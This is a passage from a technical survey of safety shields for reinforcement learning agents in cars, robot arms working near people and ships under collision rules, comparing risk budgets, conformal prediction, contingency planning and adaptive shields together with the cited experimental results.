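|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% (21%) | 0% (21%) |
| Threshold for each step | 0.1% (21%) | 24% (100%) |
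| Total risk, updated between runs | 4.9% (25%) | 16% (54%) |
| Total risk, built from past runs | 5.0% (26%) | 20% (66%) |

The per-step threshold was either far too strict or had no effect. It did better with a cautious agent whose own risk was only 1.4%. With a limit of 20%, it correctly did not intervene, while the shield updated between runs still blocked about a fifth of that agent's actions. Speed was not a problem, since even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries per second.

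All these limits apply to a single run. A taxi with a limit of 1% per trip could have a collision every hundred trips on average without violating its guarantee, so the designer has to choose a limit that accounts for the vehicle's whole working life.

### Probabilities known only within limits

A designer who has watched 200 pedestrians at a kerb and seen 20 step out would estimate the probability of stepping out at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 15%. If the true probability is 15%, the risk of keeping speed in the crossing example rises from 8.9% to 12.9%. A shield with a 10% risk limit would therefore permit the action based on the estimate, although the true risk might exceed the limit.

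*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) extends the risk budget to robust Markov decision processes, which specify a set of possible probabilities for each transition instead of a single value. The agent must stay within its budget even under the worst probabilities in each set. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the shield's guarantee holds with the same confidence. More data narrows the sets, which makes the shield less cautious. If 200 out of 2,000 pedestrians stepped out, for example, the interval would shrink to between 9% and 11%.

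In tests on three tasks, including Pac-Man, a shield based on simple estimates often broke the safety limit when it had small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met the limit, and as the number of samples grew to 20,000 per state and action, their agents' rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes, too few to detect a small risk, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof.

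Events that nobody has observed are harder to handle. If none of 1,000 pedestrians turned back halfway, the probability of turning back could still be about 0.4%. Observation alone can never show that it is zero, so the designer must either know which events are possible or assume that every possible event has some minimum probability.

The opponent in this model can change its probabilities in response to anything that has happened so far. The proof therefore covers a pedestrian who grows bolder after seeing the car slow down, as long as the probability of stepping out stays within its interval. But calculating that interval from observations assumes a fixed probability, and the interval may be wrong if the pedestrians in the data were watching faster cars.

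### Regions from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction needs no model of how people move. It works with any method for predicting their positions, including a neural network, and uses that method's past errors to estimate how large the next error could be. Suppose a designer records 99 pedestrians and measures how far each one is from the predicted position two seconds later. The designer sorts these errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.8 m. The next pedestrian will then be within 0.8 m of the predicted position with probability at least 95%.

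The proof is short. If the new pedestrian is like the others, the new error is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the error in place

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. To cover a whole path, the designer can use each pedestrian's largest error along the path instead of the error at a single moment.

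Such a region can be much smaller than one that covers everything a person could physically do. But the 95% guarantee is an average over all pedestrians, so if one in twenty runs, the region could miss every runner and still meet it. A robot that relies on a new region for each encounter also accumulates risk, just as it would with a threshold for each action.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies conformal prediction to a robot among several moving agents and assumes that their paths all come from one unknown probability distribution. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with a filter that corrects a trained controller.

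An adaptive version, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) brought to robot planning, adjusts the regions during operation, enlarging them after a miss and shrinking them slightly after each success. With a 95% target, one miss enlarges them as much as 19 successes shrink them. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses these regions to build shields during operation for a robot that moves among pedestrians and can only partly observe its surroundings. The adaptive method keeps the long-run share of successes near the target even if people's behaviour changes. But it doesn't guarantee a success at any particular moment, and the misses may come exactly when someone close to the robot does something unexpected.

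### When the others respond to the new policy

The ranking argument fails if the new pedestrian is not like the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes, and develops a planner that allows for a difference between the recorded behaviour and what the robot meets later. These changes all come from outside the ego agent, but the agent can also cause such a difference itself when other road users react to it.

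Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a car that leaves no extra margin, and calculates a radius of 0.5 m to cover prediction errors. When the car then keeps 0.5 m further away, pedestrians notice the extra caution and move more freely. The predictions get worse and the correct radius becomes 0.8 m, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the original calculation was correct.

The designer can record new data and repeat the process. If the correct radius is 0.5 m plus 0.6 times the margin, the radius grows from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.98 m and eventually settles at 1.25 m. At that point, the car's behaviour matches the data, and the guarantee holds again. But if pedestrians react more strongly and the factor is 1.2, the radius grows without limit and the car ends up standing still.

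Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated calibration converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the period before convergence. Its method enlarges the regions at each policy update to allow for how much the change might affect other people's behaviour. The designer must therefore also assume a limit on how strongly people react.

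Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy changes thousands of times during training, and each change may make the recorded errors outdated. An agent rewarded for progress may also learn to seek out situations where the regions are too small, because it can drive faster there. The designer can avoid this by freezing the policy after training, recording how people behave around it, and then calculating the regions. The guarantee then applies only to that policy, so the designer must recalibrate if the agent starts learning again.

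## Can a shield be less cautious and keep its guarantee?

Risk budgets and calibrated regions make a shield less cautious by accepting a stated share of failures. Other researchers try to let the agent make progress while giving up less of the proof. They start from what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In dense traffic, the areas that other road users could reach may cover every way forward, so a shield that forbids entering any of these areas forces the ego agent to stand still.

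The intersection shield that reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of scenarios showed a form of this. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at a simulated junction without traffic lights. A planner that guarded against the worst case waited until the whole junction was clear, while a less cautious planner drove between the other vehicles without a collision.

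### A gap that opens only if someone reacts

Better predictions alone don't keep the ego agent from freezing. Suppose it is driving at 10 m/s on a slip road, and the cars in the lane beside it are also travelling at 10 m/s, with 15 m between bumpers. All the vehicles can brake equally hard. The ego agent is 5 m long and reacts within 0.3 seconds, so it needs 3 m to the car ahead. The driver behind needs a second to react, and therefore 10 m. Merging takes a gap of 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 m, which is 3 m more than is available.

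Suppose the shield has a perfect forecast of what every driver would do if the ego agent were not there. They would all hold 10 m/s, no gap would ever grow, and the shield would block every merge. The ego agent would stop at the end of the slip road, where merging is harder because a car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² needs a gap of more than 40 m. The agent freezes because the forecast leaves out how drivers react to it, not because the forecast is uncertain. Many drivers ease off when a car signals.

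If the model includes that reaction, the driver behind brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds, which widens the gap to 17 m. At 8 m/s, this driver needs about 6 m behind the ego agent, so the merge needs 14 m in total and passes the check.

But the driver may not have noticed the signal. If the driver holds 10 m/s, the ego agent ends up with a 7 m gap behind it. If the car ahead then makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the ego agent must too, and the driver behind hits it 1.4 seconds later at about 7 m/s. A shield based on the assumption that other drivers will be courteous uses the cooperative condition again, under which one favourable move by the others is enough.

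### Two plans with the same beginning

The ego agent can signal, match the speed of the traffic and move towards the lane before deciding whether the driver will make room, as long as it can still stop on the slip road. Contingency planning applies this idea by computing two plans that begin with the same movements. The nominal plan avoids only what others will probably do, and the contingency plan avoids everything they could do within the assumed limits. The ego agent can follow the nominal plan through the shared part and still switch to the contingency plan.

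Althoff and Magdici's combination of a long plan and a verified fail-safe manoeuvre rests on the same idea. Yang and colleagues optimise both plans together, so that the nominal plan leads towards places with a comfortable way out. Their program minimises

(1 − p) · (cost of the nominal plan) + p · (cost of the contingency plan),

where the designer chooses the weight p. Both plans cover four seconds and share the first 0.4 seconds. The program replans every 0.08 seconds, which takes 34 milliseconds on average. It optimises trajectories and does not learn a policy, but a shield for a learning agent could keep the same kind of contingency plan.

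The proof is by induction, like Wang and Althoff's, with the old contingency plan as the fallback. The car must also be able to stay safe after the four seconds end. Yang and colleagues assume that drivers will not do anything "excessively irrational or deliberately adversarial" after that, which is a weaker foundation than a set of traffic rules.

Contingency planning preserves the guarantee as long as the contingency plan allows for every motion the other vehicles could make. It lets the ego agent observe the driver's reaction before committing to the merge, but it doesn't create a gap. When the ego agent passes the point where it can no longer turn back, the gap must be at least 18 m plus any distance the other vehicles could take away before the merge is complete.

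The length of the shared part strongly affects how cautious the car is. When Yang and colleagues extended it from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds or more, the car slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear. If the shared part is long enough, the contingency plan determines most of the driving and the car becomes cautious again.

### Limits learned from past behaviour

Yang and colleagues also narrow the range of accelerations by other drivers that the contingency plan must allow for. For each driver, their program keeps an ellipse that encloses every combination of forward and sideways acceleration observed so far. In the tests, the ellipse started at about ±0.2 m/s² forwards and ±0.1 m/s² sideways, a deliberate underestimate, and grew whenever the driver exceeded it. After two seconds, a limit of 0.2 m/s² leaves a car's position along the road uncertain by 0.4 m either way, compared with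 6 m for 3 m/s² and 16 m for the 8 m/s² that tyres allow.

The main experiment used a scene from NGSIM, a set of recordings of American motorway traffic. A car moves one lane to the right, pauses, and then abruptly moves right again just as the ego agent arrives at 20 m/s. Each planner met this car 33 times, from slightly different starting distances:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance | Average speed |
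|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, both based on constant speed | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Two plans, fixed limit of 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| One plan, learned limits | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two plans, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

Only the planner that combined learned limits with more than one plan came close to the speed of the planner that planned as if its prediction were correct. The planner with learned limits but only one plan was the slowest of all, though it also used different optimisation software.

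These are 33 variations on a single encounter, so the true collision rate even in this scene could be as high as 9%. The advantage also shrank when Yang and colleagues increased the sensor noise fivefold. The average speed fell to 16.4 m/s, not far above the fixed-limit planner's.

The theorem behind the method requires that no driver exceed the learned limits within the planning horizon, which nobody can check in advance. Suppose the ego agent needs two seconds to clear a junction, and a car driving steadily at 10 m/s is 24 m away. If the learned acceleration limit is 0.2 m/s², that car can cover at most 20.4 m in two seconds, so the method accepts the plan. Just as the ego agent enters the junction, the other driver accelerates at 3 m/s². The program enlarges the ellipse at the next measurement, but by then the ego agent can neither stop before the crossing point nor clear it sooner. The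 other car reaches that point after 1.9 seconds, at nearly 16 m/s, before the ego agent has cleared it.

Yang and colleagues point out that the designer can start with an ellipse that already contains the worst case. That would close the gap in the guarantee, but because the ellipse never shrinks, the program would have nothing to learn and the car would be as cautious as before. They therefore describe their guarantee as conditional on the learned limits, and rely on quick updates and an emergency stop for what it doesn't cover. Quick updates help when a driver becomes erratic gradually. In their tests with model cars, the ellipse of an erratic vehicle grew rapidly and the ego agent overtook it at a greater distance. The updates come too late if the driver's first unexpected move is already dangerous.

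### Narrowing the limits by prediction

An earlier paper, *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017), describes this trade-off as a choice between informative predictions, such as a single path, and robust ones, such as a full reachable set. It cites Volvo's City Safety, a braking system that checks whether an obstacle lies within the area the car could reach in the next half second. The system works in city traffic below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the area becomes so large that the system would interfere too often.

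One compromise is the empirical reachable set, the smallest area that contains a chosen share of recorded trajectories. If the share is 90%, an optimiser discards the tenth of the recordings whose removal shrinks the area most. This is awkward for a shield, because the discarded outliers may be the swerves it is meant to guard against. The area contains 90% of the recorded behaviour, but showing that the same figure holds for new drivers requires a further argument, such as the ranking proof used in conformal prediction.

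Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, narrowed the limits on the other car's actions in a Hamilton-Jacobi game. They took about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from predicted trajectories and sorted them into six driving modes: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. For each mode they solved the collision game in advance, limiting the other car to the range of actions found in that mode. A seventh solution, for behaviour that fits no mode, allows every physically possible action. Solving one game takes hours, but the car only has to look up the stored solution for the predicted mode.

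The simulations covered a T-junction and a roundabout, with three combinations of paths at each. Without a safety controller, the two cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times. This happened once with the physical limits and twice with the narrower limits. In five of the six cases, the narrower limits reduced the ego agent's average deviation from its planned path by 15% to 37%.

In the sixth, the deviation rose by about two thirds. The controller for avoiding cars steered the ego agent towards the kerb, and a separate controller for kerbs then pushed it further off course until it could no longer return. Each controller worked correctly, so a less cautious shield may still need a planner above it that can weigh one danger against another.

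Li and colleagues state the price openly. Their controller guarantees safety with probability

p_safety = p_predict × p_mode,

where p_predict is the probability of the predicted path and p_mode the probability that this path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the guarantee is 72%, which no one would accept for a car. The simulations could not test what happens in the remaining cases, because the other car always did exactly what the predictor expected. If a driver breaks off a left turn and goes straight on, the program switches to another stored solution, but the ego agent may already be in a state that this solution classifies as lost.

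### When new information can only relax the shield

In the junction and in the abandoned left turn, the shield became stricter after the ego agent had already relied on the looser version. A designer can avoid this by starting from the strictest assumptions and using new information only to relax them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this a formal requirement. Its shields contain symbols for unknown quantities and for bounds on those quantities. An expert proves once, with a theorem prover, that the shield is safe for every value within the bounds. Measurements tighten the bounds while the agent is running, so as part of the proof the designer must show that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe.

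One of their examples is a train whose brakes respond imperfectly. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. Full braking at B is then certain to slow the train by at least

b = θ_min · B − φ_max,

and the shield lets the train accelerate only if it could afterwards still stop within its permitted track at this rate. Take a train at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s². If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, b is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs 400 m to stop. Once measurements have raised θ_min to 0.9 and lowered φ_max to 0.05, it needs only 235 m.

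Because measurements are noisy, each update that tightens the bounds has a small risk of being wrong. The designer sets a total risk in advance, and every update uses up part of it. Once none is left, the bounds stop changing and the train remains as safe as before. Averaging many measurements makes the bounds tighter for the same risk, but an agent that could see the values might keep only the favourable ones. Feng and colleagues therefore let the agent choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and allow it to use each one in at most one update.

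In their test with another moving agent, two aircraft may be on a collision course. If the intruder follows the rules of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, it also tries to keep clear. The shield treats it as an adversary until observations establish that it complies, and then allows a gentler manoeuvre.

| Agent | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 987 | 25 | 6.7 |
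| Shield that always assumes an adversary | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Shield that can identify compliance | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

The adaptive shield recovered nearly all of the performance lost with the stricter one. Its permitted risk was one in ten million per episode, which adds up to one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes. In every case study, shielding increased computing time during training by at most 15%.

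The main problem for traffic is that the proof assumes the unknowns stay constant. An intruder that follows the rules at first and then stops fits neither of the model's two types. If it stops following them after the shield has identified it as compliant, the proof no longer applies, and the gentler manoeuvre may already have brought the aircraft too close.

Feng and colleagues do have a way to handle unknowns that vary, such as the slope of a railway track. They assume that the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre, so a measurement becomes less precise as the train moves away from where it was taken. With k = 0.0005, a bound measured 100 m back loosens by 0.05 m/s², and the proof allows for this from the start. The same method could in principle cover a driver whose habits change slowly. But a driver can go from cruising to full braking in a fraction of a second, and allowing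 for that would require such a large k that a learned limit would be out of date almost as soon as the program had learned it.

*Dynamic shields* adapt to changing requirements instead. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. On their coarsest grid, the robot sees 400 cells around it. These can be blocked in 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, too many to compute a shield for each, so they compute one shield per cell, as if that cell were the only obstacle. At each step, the program keeps only the actions allowed by the shields for all the cells that are actually blocked.

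That is not yet safe, because one obstacle may leave the robot only a left turn and another only a right turn, so no action remains. The program therefore removes such dead ends by the same repeated elimination used to compute a winning region.

The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. In 70 random navigation tasks, combining the stored shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one. It still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and each step covers only a tenth of a second of motion. The prototype is therefore too slow for a robot that can't stop and wait for each computation.

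Each step's shield must also leave the robot with an action that the next step's shield will allow. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's view as blocked. As the robot moves, it finds that some of this area is free, so the restrictions can only loosen. This argument assumes that obstacles stay still. A moving obstacle can enter a cell that the robot had counted on, and the next shield may then allow no action. Blocking every cell that an obstacle might reach would restore the guarantee, but the robot would freeze again. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work, and report that their robot sometimes got stuck even among stationary ones.

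### Choosing among the actions that remain

A shield can also hinder the agent less without changing which actions it permits. On the slip road, braking to a stop at once and keeping level with a gap may both be safe for the next second. A shield that always substitutes its fallback would brake, even though only keeping level with the gap helps the car merge.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) lets the shield look further ahead when it makes this choice. Dyna-Q is a learning method for small, discrete worlds. The agent keeps a model of the world and a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it doesn't, the program copies the part of the table that covers nearby states and practises in the model with the shield on. The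 copied values come to include the effect of the shield's corrections, and the agent uses them to pick its next action.

The safety proof is unaffected, because the chosen action must still pass the original check. It fails only where that check fails, for example because another road user does something that the safety model left out. The claim that the agent finds the best safe path requires a complete model, a long enough horizon and a static environment, since the simulation applies the present restrictions to future steps and doesn't account for how they will change. In grid worlds, Jin and colleagues found that even a short horizon can be enough to identify the best path, and that the agent coped without retraining when the world differed from its model. The method is a useful addition only when more than one safe action remains.

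Such a check examines only the proposed action, so the source of the proposal doesn't matter. SanDRA, the system by Lin and colleagues in which a language model ranks driving manoeuvres, is a good test of this because language models can misread a scene or invent parts of it, and they have little grasp of how a car moves. The program describes the traffic to the model in words and translates each proposed manoeuvre into temporal logic for the reachability check. The car follows its fail-safe trajectory if no manoeuvre passes, or if the model's answer arrives too late or makes no sense.

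Lin and colleagues used both off-the-shelf models and models they had trained further on recorded driving. In the training examples for ranked lists, the human driver's manoeuvre came first, followed by randomly chosen feasible ones. A model trained this way is unlikely to learn to rank its second and third choices well. That can slow the car's progress, because the car may carry out a poor manoeuvre or fall back on braking, but it does not weaken the check.

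A narrower prediction does weaken the guarantee. Lin and colleagues state that the strength of their guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts what other road users will do.

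## Do the methods work for robots near people and ships at sea?

Shields for robots near people and for ships use the same kinds of calculation as shields for cars, but with different assumptions and guarantees. Car shields rely on lanes, traffic law and drivers who mostly respect both. A person reaching across a workbench isn't bound by any such rules. Ships have rules but no lanes, and they take a long time to stop.

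### An arm that stops before anyone can touch it

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield for a six-joint robot arm mounted on a table where a person is working. The shield assumes only that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that sensors measure the body's position within a known error. It does not predict what the person will do. It encloses each body part and each section of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

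The learning agent proposes new joint angles every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checks a short piece of the motion towards those angles, followed by full braking along the same path. It accepts the piece if the arm would stop before any of the capsules that enclose it could meet the area the person could reach. Otherwise the arm performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm always has a verified way to stop, because it starts at rest and every accepted piece includes a verified braking manoeuvre.

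Suppose one joint turns at its top speed of 2 rad/s, and the tip of the arm is half a metre from that joint. Under the shield's braking limits, the arm stops in about 0.23 seconds, and the tip travels another 0.11 m. The person's hand could move 0.46 m in that time, so the arm may continue only if the gap between the hand and the tip is more than about 0.57 m. If the shield checked only once per 200-millisecond action, the gap would have to be about twice as large. Frequent checks let the arm work much closer to people, and each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

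Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. In the first task, the arm had to reach random positions. The unshielded agent had dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded agent had none. Both reached the goal about 65% of the time, although the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. Most of the shielded agent's failures were timeouts, usually because the person was blocking the goal.

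In the second task, the person stood in the direct path to the goal. Only the shielded agent learned to go around the person. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that. Because a collision ended the episode, the unshielded agent rarely experienced the results of taking a longer route. Increasing the collision penalty did not help.

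These are good results, but they come from a single recording with varied positions and starting times. The recorded person also couldn't see the arm, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people would behave around it.

### Why stopping is enough for an arm

In the first task, about 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these collisions as safe because the arm had already stopped, so their guarantee is a form of passive safety.

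Passive safety protects people much better at a workbench than on a motorway, where drivers may be unable to avoid a stopped car. Someone who bumps into a stationary arm is moving at walking or reaching speed and can usually stop or step back. An arm bolted to a table also has no traffic behind it, so its emergency stop endangers nobody else.

In some robot tasks, however, stopping is not safe. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a simulated task in which a robot must press the correct button and avoid the others. A button can become a wrong one the moment the robot touches it, so a robot at rest can still break the rule. The researchers therefore had to leave the buttons out of the shield's guarantee.

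### Fewer emergency stops

Frequent hard braking is unpleasant for people nearby and wears out the arm. Subtracting reward for each intervention can discourage it, but the penalty is difficult to tune. In the button task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent prioritize avoiding interventions above everything else.

Thumm and colleagues instead check the whole proposed action before the arm starts to move. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes, or looks for the farthest point towards the agent's target that the arm can safely reach. The original shield still checks every short piece of motion, so a poor substitute action can't weaken the guarantee.

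In a simulated reaching task near a person, the original shield had to intervene in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full episode of 400 steps. Both kinds of substitute reduced this to around 0.25%. Random substitutes did not lower the agent's reward, and the second kind lowered it only a little. A standard method that limits the expected number of interventions failed to learn the task well. The trained agents also ran on a real arm, where the substitutes produced smoother movements.

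### Contact that should not injure

A robot arm that must stop before every possible contact spends much of its time stopped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below the injury limit for the body part it could hit. The limit also depends on whether the person can move away, since a hand trapped against a table cannot give way when the arm hits it.

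For a tool with a sharp edge, the limits for a hand are 0.375 joules in free contact and 0.02 joules in clamping. If the arm strikes with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, as in one of the tests, these limits allow speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. The shield can therefore allow contact at about four times the speed if it can prove that clamping is impossible. It can do so when the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or when every point on that section of the arm is moving away from the table's surface.

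To measure the effect, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm working beside them. The table gives the share of its planned motion that the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an arm that had no shield:

| Safety rule | Motion completed | Proved safe under their assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
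| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No, because sharp tools can still injure |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Allow contact, but assume it is always clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| Allow contact, with separate limits for clamping and free contact | 92.6% | Yes |

The third rule is essentially the one in the 2022 shield. On a real arm, the share completed was 56% with that rule and 94% with the new shield. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place motion in these tests rather than a learned policy, but the check works the same way for both. The researchers also made the arm hit force sensors and a pendulum, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

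The extra speed depends on a stronger assumption about people. Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so the impact speed is never higher than the arm's speed. If a hand swings at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that approaches at 0.42 m/s, the impact has more than 20 times the energy the shield is designed for. The 2022 shield does not depend on this assumption, because its arm would already be at rest at contact.

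Stopping is also not enough if the shield permits contact, because a stationary robot arm can keep a person's hand pinned. The researchers limit only the initial impact and rely on a separate reaction to handle sustained pressure. In their tests, this reaction took effect within 100 milliseconds.

*ContactRL* (2025) uses a barrier function to keep the kinetic energy of the arm's tip below a fixed limit. This is meant to limit the contact force too, but an energy limit alone does not guarantee that, because the force also depends on the stiffness of the body part the arm hits. In the formula that Thumm and colleagues take from the safety standard, the force is √(2KT), where T is the energy and K is the stiffness. At the same energy, a body part four times as stiff experiences twice the force.

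*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) provides six simulated tasks for comparing learning methods that use this type of shield.

### Collision rules for ships in temporal logic

An international convention called COLREGS sets the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. When two ships meet head-on, both must turn right. When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its right must give way. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the ship it is passing. The ship that does not have to give way must keep its course and speed, so it can break the rules by stopping.

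A shield for ships therefore has to do more than keep the ego agent out of dangerous areas. As Krasowski points out, a rule that requires a particular manoeuvre is hard to express as a set of states to avoid. Krasowski and Althoff wrote the rules in temporal logic for their shield in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. In simplified form, with their time limits, the rule for a ship that must give way at a crossing is

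G( crossing → F₍₀,₁₃₀₎ right turn ∧ F₍₆₀,₂₀₀₎ no collision course ).

G means "always", and F means "at some moment in this interval", with the interval given in seconds. When a crossing encounter begins that would last at least a minute, the ship must turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. It must also be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

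Six modes cover the possible situations: no conflict, four kinds of encounter (keeping course, crossing, head-on and overtaking), and emergency. Krasowski and Althoff proved that two ships can never meet the conditions for more than one encounter mode at once. The emergency rule takes priority over all the others.

### Finding a legal manoeuvre

The agent normally chooses among combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. When the agent has to keep its course, the shield masks every action except continuing straight ahead at the same speed. When the agent has to give way, the shield searches for manoeuvres made up of 40-second segments.

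The first segment must turn the ship far enough for the other crew to notice. Turning at 0.012 rad/s for 40 seconds is enough, as it changes the ship's heading by about 27 degrees. The shield then checks that the ships stay apart during the segment and are not on a collision course at its end. If the check fails, the program adds another segment, in which the ship either repeats the turn or goes straight at a constant or increasing speed. The search continues up to 200 seconds ahead. The agent can choose only first actions that lead to a verified manoeuvre, and it must follow a verified branch until the conflict is over.

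For these checks, the shield assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed. A single predicted path would be too weak for a hard guarantee against collisions, but Krasowski and Althoff justify the assumption by noting that the rules require the other ship to behave this way in crossing and overtaking encounters. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should turn away too, so the assumption makes the agent turn further than necessary.

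### When the other ship does not give way

The shield uses set-based prediction to detect an emergency. It computes everywhere the other ship could be during the next three minutes, if it never exceeds 10 m/s or accelerates by more than 0.045 m/s². These limits leave its position uncertain by up to 729 m either way, about four lengths of the simulated container ship. If the ego agent's present course enters this region, an emergency controller takes over:

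- Normally, it steers behind the other ship's stern.
- If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, it first turns 90 degrees, because steering for the stern would bring the ships closer together.
- If the other ship is behind and still far away, it speeds up, provided that the prediction shows this will resolve the emergency.

The proof does not show that these manoeuvres prevent a collision. COLREGS requires a ship in this position to minimise the risk, but does not define what that means or specify a state in which the ship would stay safe indefinitely. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they therefore cannot verify that the controller reduces the risk. Their formal rule requires only that the ship continue the emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed, and the controller itself defines that manoeuvre.

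They trained agents on randomly generated encounters between two ships and tested them on 600 others. They also used 49 critical encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent reached its goal, with the collision rate in brackets, averaged over ten training runs:

| Agent | Generated encounters | Recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|
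| No shield | 86.8% (3.1%) | 83.1% (0.4%) |
| No shield, extra reward for following the rules | 90.7% (2.9%) | 84.7% (0.4%) |
| The same agent, with a shield added after training | 47.6% (0%) | 82.4% (0%) |
| Trained with the shield | 86.3% (0%) | 78.2% (0%) |

The shielded agents never broke the rules for normal encounters, while the unshielded ones broke them more than twice per generated encounter on average. The agent trained with the shield reached its goal about four percentage points less often than the best unshielded agent, and its runs took 19% longer. This loss is small compared with the one at city junctions.

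Adding the shield only after training nearly halved how often agents reached their goal in generated encounters, although the same approach had worked well for lane changes on motorways. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the shield took the agents into situations they had rarely seen in training. In the recorded encounters, which were easier, agents without the shield collided in only two of 490 runs (0.4%), so the absence of collisions with the shield is weak evidence that it prevents them.

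The generated encounters test one kind of rule-breaking, because the other ship keeps a nearly constant course and speed and so never gives way when it should. The emergency controller acted in 6% of the time steps for the agent trained with the shield, and no collision followed. But the other ships do not turn towards the agent at the last moment or respond to its manoeuvres, so the tests show little about how it would handle a ship that behaves erratically.

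### More than two ships

With three ships, the COLREGS rules can contradict each other. The agent may have to keep its course for one ship and turn for another, and the rules do not specify which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff therefore restrict their proof to two ships.

Methods without such a proof can handle harder conditions. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with a barrier function that accounts for errors in the ship's sensors. In simulation, the vessel succeeded in 82% of runs with ten other ships, which was more ships than it was trained with. This is useful progress for crowded water, but it is far from a guarantee of safety.

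*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) generates waypoints for a path that will probably comply with the rules. It needs less computing time than the shield and no model of how other ships move, but it offers no guarantees. This method may be good enough for simulated traffic, where a mistake does no harm.

### What makes each proof possible

The settings differ in how far others can move before the ego agent stops, and in whether it is safe afterwards. The table uses the arm's top joint speed, a car braking from 30 m/s at 11.5 m/s², and the simulated container ship slowing from 9.5 m/s at its limit of 0.24 m/s²:

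| | Robot arm | Car on a motorway | Ship on the open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 0.23 s | 2.6 s | 40 s |
| Distance others can cover meanwhile | 0.46 m at 2 m/s | 78 m at 30 m/s | 400 m at 10 m/s |
| State in which the proof can end | Standing still | A safe distance from other cars | None defined |
| Shared rules the proof needs | None | Traffic law | COLREGS, for two ships |
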